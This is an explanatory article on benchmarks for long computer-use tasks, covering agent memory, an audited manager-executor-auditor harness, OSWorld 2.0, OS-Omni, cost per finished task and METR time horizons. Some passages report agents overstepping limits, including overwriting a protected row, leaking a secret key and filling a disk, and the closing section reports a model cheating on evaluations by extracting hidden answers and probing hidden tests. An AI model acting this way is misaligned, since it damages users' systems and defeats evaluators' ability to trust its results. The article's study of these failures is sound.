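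The agent also rereads its episodes from time to time and revises its notes. Each note cites the episodes behind it, and the episodes never change. If the expense agent wrongly wrote "43.60" in its notes at step 12, an ordinary summary would preserve the mistake for the rest of the task. With this kind of memory, the agent could still check the original photograph at step 200.

Su and colleagues tested the system with three models on Minecraft and on KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards. They compared it with agents that had other kinds of memory and agents that had none. With GPT-6 Astra, the system mined a diamond from scratch in every run. It reached 16 of the 24 milestones on the way to defeating the game's dragon, while the best competitor averaged 12.7. On KiCad, its mean reward was 0.440, compared with 0.400 for the best competitor and 0.267 for an agent without lasting memory.

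About three-quarters of the KiCad gain comes from having some lasting memory, and the particular design adds the rest. The Minecraft result is stronger evidence for the design, although the agent still missed a third of the milestones. Minecraft probably suits the design because an agent exploring a large world has to find its way back to places, which an agent working in a spreadsheet rarely has to do.

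### Separating the work from the record of the work

Notes don't help if they wrongly record a subtask as finished. In an ordinary harness, the model that does a subtask also judges whether it is finished, and if the model is wrong, the next subtask starts from a false premise. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs among three roles that work in rounds.

The manager keeps a record of each requirement, file produced and fact discovered, and marks every entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager has no access to the computer. At the start of each round, it chooses one subtask and writes a contract with a goal, acceptance criteria, limits and the relevant earlier findings. The executor carries out the contract in a fresh context and reports what it did. The auditor then inspects the computer, also in a fresh context and with read-only access,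 and reports what has actually changed.

Let g be the goal, T_i the task record in round i, c_i the contract, x_i the state of the computer after the round, r_i the executor's report and v_i the auditor's. Then

(x_i, r_i) = Executor(g, T_i, c_i, x_{i−1})

v_i = Auditor(g, T_i, c_i, r_i, x_i)

(T_{i+1}, c_{i+1}) = Manager(g, T_i, v_1, …, v_i)

The executor's report r_i goes only to the auditor, which may use it to find the right files or windows. The report doesn't appear in the last line, so the executor can't mark its own work as completed. The harness also checks for changes during the audit. If the auditor alters anything relevant to the task, its report can't count as proof of completion. The executor has up to 30 minutes per round and the other two have five minutes each, for at most 25 rounds.

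| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary set-up (%) | LongHorizon-Harness (%) | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8 | 80.7 | Nothing: both use Claude Code |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7 | 77.2 | Nothing: both use Claude Code |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 8.3 | The ordinary set-up lacks the command line |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6 | 35.3 | The ordinary set-up lacks the command line |

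These scores count only tasks completed in full. The first two rows are the better evidence, because the model and coding harness are the same in both columns and only the added roles differ. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work, and scores rose in all eight of its subject areas. In the last two rows, the command line may account for some of the gain, and the numbers are small. Qwen went from completing three of 108 tasks to nine, and Claude from seven of 34 to twelve.

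The result from Ma and colleagues does not show that Qwen beats the models on WeaveBench's official list, because they gave their agents administrator rights on the test machine, which the official runs did not have. Their introduction says the result nearly doubles the best official score of 41.2 percent, but they later treat the official scores only as reference points.

In one logged task, a dialog box in the network program Wireshark stopped responding. Without the task record, the agent recognised this but tried the same dialog for more than 400 further steps, because its observation was buried in a long history. With the record, the failure was listed as an open problem, and the agent collected the missing evidence elsewhere in later rounds. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

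In another task, the agent had to take screenshots of the errors in a spreadsheet before repairing them. The ordinary agent took one screenshot and then started repairs, which erased the errors it had not yet captured. The manager kept the missing screenshots on its list of requirements, so the next executor took them before making repairs.

On WeaveBench, the three roles together used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, but on Terminal-Bench they used 24 percent fewer. Most of the added tokens come from the auditor, since the manager never used more than about 8 percent of the total. The three roles also add less token use with a stronger model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, Qwen's use rose from 10.7 to 34.3 million tokens per task, while Claude's fell from 16.5 to 11.1 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that Claude needed fewer rounds of repair.

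Both models' average scores on the games went up. Most of Qwen's gain came from six tasks it had failed almost completely before, and it did slightly or moderately worse on six others. Scores on short analytical problems rose only slightly and sometimes fell. An auditor can send bad work back, but that helps only if the executor is able to improve it.

### How good does the checker have to be?

A rough calculation shows why an auditor can make such a difference. Divide the 318 steps into 20 rounds. At 99 percent per step, each round succeeds with probability q ≈ 0.85. Suppose the auditor catches a share d of the failed rounds and the agent repeats each of those until the auditor accepts the result. The round then ends correctly with probability

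Q = q + (1 − q)d·q + ((1 − q)d)²·q + … = q / (1 − (1 − q)d)

and the whole task with probability Q^20.

| Share of failed rounds caught | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Half | 19 |
| Nine in ten | 71 |
| 99 in 100 | 97 |

When the checker catches nine in ten failures, repeating rounds adds only about 15 percent to the agent's work, not counting the audits. A checker that catches half of the failures is much less useful than it sounds, because the rest still accumulate over 20 rounds.

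The calculation is too optimistic in at least three ways. It assumes that the agent can undo a failed round, that the auditor never rejects good work, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The MacAgentBench results give good reason to doubt the last assumption.

Ma and colleagues also normally use the same model in all three roles. The auditor starts without the executor's reasoning, so errors in that reasoning won't mislead it, but it may well make the same mistake on its own. If the model misreads the amount on the receipt as 43.60 once, it could easily do so again. A check against the employee's bank statement would be much more likely to catch the error because it relies on different evidence.

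Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of a simpler check. After all subtasks are finished, their harness compares the result with the original request and repairs any defects it finds. They ran GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday tasks with both this check and the division into subtasks, with each alone, and with neither. The score gives partial credit.

| Set-up | Score | Tasks with full marks | Average time (minutes) |
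|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 52 | 27.6 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 54 | 38.1 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 51 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 53.6 |

The final check raised the score as much as subtasks did and added only two minutes, compared with more than ten for subtasks. Used alone, it didn't increase the number of perfect results. It mostly prevented complete failures, cutting the number of tasks that scored zero from nine to two. Differences of a few tasks out of 104 could easily be due to chance, and another language model did the grading. Even so, the check is probably the better choice for anyone using only one of the two.

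### When only the user knows

LongHorizon-Harness allows the manager to stop and ask whenever progress depends on information or permission from the user. For example, the receipt's date, 03/04/2026, could mean 3 April or 4 March, and the agent cannot tell which if nothing else on the computer gives the date. If it guesses wrong, the auditor will compare the claim with the same wrong guess and approve it. The employee can answer the question in a second.

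Agents often fail to use such an option. In *Computer Agent Arena*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set their own tasks, and two unnamed agents attempted each one on identical computers in the cloud. The user then watched both recordings, chose the better attempt and said whether each agent had done the task correctly. Besides using clicks and keystrokes, the agents could call the user.

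Wang and colleagues had 2,201 votes on 12 agents after removing unsuitable entries. The votes came from a platform with 1,058 users, most of them paid participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of correct results, at 52.3 percent, compared with 37.4 percent for OpenAI's Operator and 34.3 percent for GPT-5.

Their error analysis found agents that forgot earlier information and drifted from their plans in long tasks. It also found agents that looked for too little information and rarely asked for clarification. Other failures were more ordinary, such as choosing the wrong tool or clicking imprecisely. Users cared most about whether a result was correct, but they also preferred agents that recovered from their errors and asked sensible questions, even when other agents had completed about as much of the task.

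All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date, but their reluctance to ask questions could persist. When developers train a model on tasks that a program can check, there is usually no user to answer questions, so the model gets no reward for asking them. Asking too often would also be a failure, because an agent that checks every field with the employee saves her very little work.

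### Whole projects

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, December 2026) tests these abilities together. It has 32 everyday projects, collected from people of varied backgrounds, and the agent has to finish each one without further help. The agent works in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services that keep track of what has happened, and it can also run code. A project may take thousands of steps.

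Each project consists of several subtasks, and a later one may need a decision the agent made earlier, a number it calculated or a file it produced. Programs inspect the final state of the services, and other graders assess the files against written criteria. Each project has 195 criteria on average.

The best model fully completed 31.5 percent of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5 percent with a widely used harness. No combination of model and harness finished any project.

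If each project had just five subtasks and each subtask succeeded independently 38.5 percent of the time, an agent would finish fewer than one project in a hundred, so we should expect it to finish none of the 32. To finish half of such projects, it would have to complete 87 percent of subtasks.

Chua also tested some of the subtasks both inside and outside their projects, with the same scoring criteria, and agents did substantially worse inside. This is more informative than the zero because the work itself was no harder, so something about its place in a long project made the agents do worse. They may have started from a wrong number or a bad file left by an earlier stage, which calls for an audit between stages. Or they may have lost track of the instructions in a crowded context, which calls for better memory.

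Agents are far from perfect at separate requests too. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests 77 such requests, and the best agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, met its strict standard on 54.55 percent. Its tasks and standards differ from those of HandsOffBench, so the difference between 54.55 and 38.5 doesn't measure the effect of task length.

A harness added only seven points on HandsOffBench, while LongHorizon-Harness added 29 on WeaveBench. Much of that difference could come from the tasks. But most widely used harnesses still let the same model do the work and decide whether it is finished, and an independent audit ought to help most in a project with dependent stages.

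## What benchmarks of long computer tasks show

The best agents complete about nine in ten tasks on OSWorld, a widely used computer benchmark, but only about a third of the tasks on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. Much of the gap comes from the length of the tasks. A typical task takes a person two minutes in OSWorld and more than an hour and a half in OSWorld 2.0. XLANG Lab, a research group, led the work on both benchmarks.

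OSWorld was released in April 2024, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version in July 2025. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent by June 2026. In August, the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) kept by Yutori, a company that makes web agents, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2 percent. All three scores are well above the human comparison group's, and the benchmark has little room left to separate strong agents.

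### The expense claim, made realistic

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. The benchmark includes working copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, filled with records that agree with one another. In ten tasks, a new message arrives while the agent is working. In some tasks, a language model plays a user who answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

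One of the tasks is an expense claim, for which the whole request is "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." The agent has to read a guide to the company's account codes and upload rules, then operate an old-fashioned portal. It has to find the right amount among cluttered receipts and match orders in the email account with charges in the bank account. Some of the employee's details appear only in a claim she filed earlier. Partway through, an email changes what she can claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only she can settle, so the agent should ask her before submitting anything.

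When the agent stops, programs compare the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, which average 27 per task and can be reached in any order. Code does most of the checking, and a language model's judgement accounts for 11.5 percent of the total score. The checkpoints are used to calculate both a full-completion score and a partial-credit score. The official leaderboard reports both, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts full completion.

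Claude Opus 4.7 retained most of the evidence for the claim throughout the long process, but the exact daily allowance and the attachment details were no longer accurate by the time it submitted.

### What goes wrong after the clicking is right

Agents lost track of requirements, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. These mistakes caused more failures than an inability to click or write code, which was rarely the cause.

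Two strong models failed a purchase-order task in different ways. During the task, messages in the team chat override an earlier rule and then change the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 used the spreadsheet program on screen and kept the spreadsheet's structure intact, but missed one of the approvals. These methods match the models' general habits. Code, programming interfaces and files accounted for 78 percent of GPT-5.5's activity, while Opus 4.7 divided its activity evenly between those and the screen, with about 37 percent on each.

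Longer tasks were much harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison fully completed more than 10 percent of tasks that should take 137 to 163 minutes, and none fully completed a longer one. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so the agents still got a good deal done.

Length only partly explains how hard a task is for agents. Of the tasks that should take a person under half an hour, only 11.1 percent were easy for agents, meaning that five models averaged more than 0.7 in partial credit. Another 44.4 percent were hard, with an average below 0.3. In one booking task, a pop-up drifts across the page. A person closes it easily, but the agent clicks where it was when the screenshot was taken.

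The *OSWorld 2.0* paper also reports that agents spent less than 7 percent of their activity on recovering from errors and repairing them, and predicts large gains from more self-repair. Better repair would help, for the reasons given in the arithmetic of long tasks, but the share of activity spent on repair is a poor measure of how well agents do it. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share and had one of the lowest scores, probably because it had more errors to repair.

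An agent can also do damage that the final score doesn't reflect. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, without noticing that one of the files contained a secret key. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 attempts. Only some of the tasks have separate checks for such side effects.

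### From a fifth to about a third

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6 percent of tasks and earning 54.8 percent partial credit. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on 3 September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Later scores therefore come from developers' announcements and from two companies that helped make the benchmark, Snorkel AI and Simular. Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent benchmarks, collects these scores, with notes on how each run worked. The first two rows below are from the launch, and the rest are later.

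| System | Full completion (%) | Partial credit (%) | Harness and conditions | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | Official harness, several actions per step | Benchmark's makers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Official harness, several actions per step | Benchmark's makers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | 500-step limit | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | 500-step limit, several actions per step | Snorkel AI |
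| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | Meta's own harness | Meta (developer) |
| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Simular's own agent | Simular (developer) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2 | Offline subset, best of three runs | Google (developer) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | Offline subset, simulated delays | OpenAI (developer) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Modified tasks and grading | Anthropic (developer) |

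Steel.dev gives 32.0 percent as the best full-completion score it tracks, although its top row lists 41.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. It presumably excludes that score because Anthropic says it changed the tasks and grading for the run. "About a third" is the safer summary until someone runs Fable 5.1 or a newer model under the official settings.

The partial-credit score is easy to mistake for the share of tasks completed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* and Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived* both reported its 72.6 percent without mentioning partial credit, so a reader could easily conclude that Astra finishes nearly three tasks in four. Any claim that an agent completes "73 percent of tasks" on OSWorld 2.0 is wrong, because the two scores in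 the table that round to 73, Astra's and Simular Sai's, both include partial credit. Sai finished 28 percent of the tasks.

Astra's full-completion score is missing from the table, but the other rows suggest a range. Let F be the share of tasks an agent finishes, P its partial-credit score and u the average credit it earns on tasks it does not finish. Then

P = F + (1 − F)u, and so u = (P − F) / (1 − F)

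The value of u is 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.51 for Muse Spark, 0.54 for Opus 5 and 0.62 for Simular Sai. If Astra's u is between 0.51 and 0.62, it would have finished 27 to 44 percent of the tasks.

Even that may be a slight overestimate. The offline subset leaves out part of the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent on it under OpenAI's simulated delays, about three points more than in other runs. But OpenAI reports that Astra is much faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with roughly 75 for Sol.

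The formula also shows that newer agents finish more tasks than those from June and get further with the ones they don't finish. A person who takes over an unfinished task may therefore save some time, if she can tell which parts are right.

### Six platforms

OSWorld 2.0 runs on a single kind of desktop. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skill carries over to other devices, using nine models on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The first release, from November 2026, has 48 tasks for each platform and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. In 180 of the 300 tasks, the agent uses programs the researchers wrote for activities such as banking, shopping and travel booking, because real ones would change between tests. Automated checks of the final state determine whether each task passes or fails.

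People needed about 68 steps but only 201 seconds on average to complete a task, or about three seconds per step. The tasks take more than four times as many steps as those in the original OSWorld, but less than twice as much time.

| | Linux | Android | Web | Windows | macOS | iOS | Desktop and phone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6 | 72.6 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
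| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8 | 66.7 | 81.3 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 18.8 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.8 | 8.3 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 16.7 | 23.5 |

Shen and colleagues stress that all three leading models beat people on Linux and that even the best models fall far short of them on iOS and macOS. In their table, Claude and Astra also beat people on Android, and Astra and Gemini beat them on the web. The people tested had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before, so an experienced user would probably score above 77 percent.

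Claude leads Astra only because of how the average weights the tasks. The 12 combined tasks count as much as the 48 tasks on any one platform, and Claude solved ten of the 12 while Astra solved seven. If every task counts equally, Astra leads by 201 solved tasks to 200.

The errors resemble those in the expense claim example. In the bank program, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel program, another agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. In other cases, the screen looked right, but the agent had not saved the change. When agents lose information, the harness may be part of the cause, because it gives them only the current screenshot and the last three steps.

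### Professional work

Three other benchmarks are built around jobs rather than devices. *Agents' Last Exam*, released in June 2026, contains more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents use real software on Windows and Linux, through the screen and the command line, and then programs and language models compare the agents' files with hidden reference answers. Only about a third of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, so the benchmark tests professional output more than screen control.

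*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reported that agents fully passed less than 1 percent of the hardest tier on average. Later headline scores on the benchmark are much higher. Business Standard gives 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put the new Astra 5.2 points above its predecessor and 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Together, these figures imply about 64.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59.0 percent for Fable 5.2. These scores include partial credit and cover all difficulty levels, so they don't show how much of the hardest tier agents can now finish.

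IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. The exclusion can't explain Astra's lead, because full marks on all nine would raise Fable's average only to about 62 percent.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's work is as good as an expert's. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, who have an average of 14 years' experience, and 220 of the tasks are public. Experienced people in the same occupation compare the model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one that an expert made, without knowing which is which. There is also an automatic grader. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties, so a model whose work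 is as good as the experts' would score at least 50 percent.

GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent on this measure and GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 percent in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Both are OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as the first model to perform at or above expert level on well-specified tasks, and said it worked more than 11 times as fast as experts at less than 1 percent of the cost. The claim of expert-level performance covers only tasks for which somebody has already decided what the document should contain and gathered the material for it. The cost comparison also overstates the savings if a professional then has to check the result.

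GDPval v2, which OpenAI uses internally, has longer workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and used 22 percent fewer output tokens. Outsiders can't repeat an internal test, so the result is weaker evidence than one on the public tasks.

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has a stricter standard. It uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Agents have since improved so much on other benchmarks that this figure is a poor guide to the present.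 It does show how much two measures of professional work could differ within a few months, with 2.5 percent on this one and 70.9 percent on the other.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Benchmark | System and score | Date | Measure | Harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | August 2026 | Full completion | Screen only, 100 steps | Yutori |
| OS-Omni | Claude Opus 5.5, 68.5% | November 2026 | Full completion, averaged over platforms | Screenshots only, mostly 300 steps | Shen and colleagues |
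| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5, 31.4% | July 2026 or later | Full completion | Several actions per step, 500 steps | Steel.dev |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 64.5% | November 2026 | Partial credit | Screen and command line, second-highest effort or above | OpenAI (own figure) |
| GDPval | GPT-5.2, 70.9% | December 2025 | Wins and ties against experts | Task material supplied | The Decoder (OpenAI's own figure) |
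| GDPval v2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | Internal score | OpenAI's own | OpenAI (own figure) |

The first three rows use the same kind of measure, and scores fall as task length rises from about two minutes to three and then to 96. Differences in models and harnesses may explain part of this fall, but the same agents also did worse on longer tasks within OSWorld 2.0. No agent finished a whole project in HandsOffBench, which continues the pattern.

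The amount of information the agent receives matters almost as much. GDPval tasks come with a brief and the relevant files, whereas 43 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 depend on unstated information, such as the employee number in an old claim. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they received more context, so a person who writes a good brief has already done part of the agent's work.

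A step limit can change the gap between two models' scores. On OSWorld 2.0 with a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 earned 46.7 percent partial credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 20.3 percent. With 500 steps, they were nearly equal, at 49.5 and 49.1 percent. GPT-5.5 sends several actions in each step, while Opus 4.7 sent one at a time in these runs, so GPT-5.5 could take more actions within the same limit. When Opus 4.7 could also send several actions per step, its partial credit barely changed, but the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 13.9 to 18.2 percent. A change of harness made a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, raising Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent.

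Who does the testing seems to matter less, at least on OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic reported 70.6 percent for Opus 5, and Snorkel AI measured 68.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 62.6 and Snorkel measured 62.7. Snorkel helped make the benchmark but has no competing model. The developers' figures are close to Snorkel's in these two cases, which is some reason to trust similar figures that nobody has checked.

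### What a finished task costs

Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 72 dollars per task on OSWorld 2.0, roughly what 1.6 hours of work costs at 45 dollars an hour. But the employer of a person usually gets a finished task for that money, and the user of this agent got one in about a fifth of cases. If an attempt costs c, a person spends v on checking each result, and the agent finishes a share F of tasks, then each finished task costs

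(c + v) / F

The table applies this with no checking and with 10 dollars' worth per attempt, which is an assumption for the sake of illustration.

| System | Cost per attempt ($) | Full completion (%) | Per finished task, no checking ($) | Per finished task, with checking ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.40 | 20.6 | 351 | 400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.50 | 13.0 | 196 | 273 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.40 | 4.6 | 52 | 270 |
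| Simular Sai | 15.70 | 28.3 | 56 | 91 |

MiniMax is cheap before the cost of checking is included, but someone has to go through 108 results to find the five good ones. Simular Sai is the cheapest with checking included, although both of its figures come from its developer. If those figures are right, a finished task costs about three-quarters less than it did with the best agent in June, and most of the saving comes from cheaper attempts rather than more successes.

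The trend has continued on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a third as much per task as GPT-6 Astra and about 5 percent as much as Fable 5.2. The comparison with Fable uses GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" effort level and Fable at its maximum, and the last increases in effort tend to be the most expensive. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percent and produced about 37,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.8 scored 20.6 percent and produced about 224,000.

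### One system or several?

Companies present their leading models as able to do almost any work on a computer. The OS-Omni results support this claim in one sense, because the same three models take the top three places on every platform, so nobody needs one model for phones and another for spreadsheets. Their lead over the fourth-place model is more than 20 points on every platform except Linux and iOS.

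The agents can attempt all the tasks, but their success rates vary more than people's. People's rates differ by about 11 percentage points between their easiest and hardest columns, compared with 44 points for Claude and 77 for Gemini. GLM-5.3 solves more than two-thirds of the Linux tasks but only one in sixteen of the Windows tasks, though the annotators adjusted the tasks to be about equally hard on each platform.

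Lack of practice probably explains much of the gap on Apple's systems. Developers can copy and reset a Linux machine cheaply, so an agent can train on thousands of them at once, whereas macOS and iOS need Apple's hardware. Business Today has reported that OpenAI is buying thousands of Mac minis to train agents. If lack of practice is the cause, the gap should close fairly soon. It is less clear how agents will do on software that no developer has trained them on.

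The leading model also varies by type of task. Astra leads on Windows and the web, Gemini on Linux, and Claude on macOS, iOS, Android and the combined tasks. Some of these leads are only two or three tasks and could be chance. Others are too large to be chance, such as Claude's 20 iOS tasks against Gemini's nine. A user who always picked the best model for the platform would solve 215 of the 300 tasks, a modest gain over the 201 Astra solves alone. That total, 71.7 percent, is still below the human rate of 76.5 percent by the same count.

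Which model does better similarly depends on the kind of difficulty. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision (51.2 to 43.9 percent). Opus 4.7 earned more on tasks where the agent has to know when to ask the user (52.0 to 43.1 percent), although only six tasks test this.

In professional fields, the evidence for a single best system comes mainly from OpenAI. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Agents' Last Exam and passes legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that Astra for Law, a version set up for lawyers, does even better on the legal test.

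## How task length is measured, and what real work shows

Agents do worse on longer tasks in almost every benchmark described so far. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task an agent can handle with a time horizon. This is the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the agent itself may work for only ten minutes.

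METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps. On a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, the time human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### From human times to a curve

METR has skilled people attempt each task and takes the average time of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, it estimates a time. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve for each model, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve predicts the probability of success p from the human time t:

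p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p = 1/2 when t = h, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is

h₈₀ = h · 2^(−ln 4 / β)

If an agent completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks, its odds of success fall by a factor of 16 over four doublings of task length. Each doubling therefore halves the odds (β = ln 2, or about 0.69).

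| Human time | Odds of success | Probability of success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4:1 | 80 |
| 2 hours | 2:1 | 67 |
| 4 hours | 1:1 | 50 |
| 8 hours | 1:2 | 33 |
| 16 hours | 1:4 | 20 |

The agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. METR's actual fits use results from the whole set of tasks, and those results are never this regular.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

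The half-life model, which applies the s^n formula to working time, assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task. Success then falls as

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 80% horizon is always log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Measured pairs allow a test of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the pair for that model. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, and the remaining figures are values that METR published in the first half of 2026.

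| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted by half-life | 80% horizon, measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 77 s | 37 s | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 min | 77 s | 29 s | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 63 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 5 h or more | about 4 h | 0.25 or less |

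The half-life model's prediction is too high in every row, usually by a factor of two to four. Agents fail at short tasks and succeed at long ones more often than a constant risk of failure would imply. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model predicts 94 percent success on 27-minute tasks, but the measured rate is 80 percent. On 19-hour tasks it predicts 6 percent, while a logistic curve through the two measured horizons gives about 31 percent. This is probably because, as on MacAgentBench, an agent completes some tasks reliably and fails others every time, even when they are equally long.

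Anyone who needs dependable work should therefore look up the 80% horizon rather than calculate it from the 50% one. Even 80% may be too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all, and he asks for data at 95% or 99%. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held at 95%, the model's horizon at that level would be about two minutes. It may well not hold, because a few faulty tasks can distort that end of the curve.

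### How the old chart became unstable

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's 50% horizons from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

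To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more.

Cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same simple harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

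| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Not at all | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | – |

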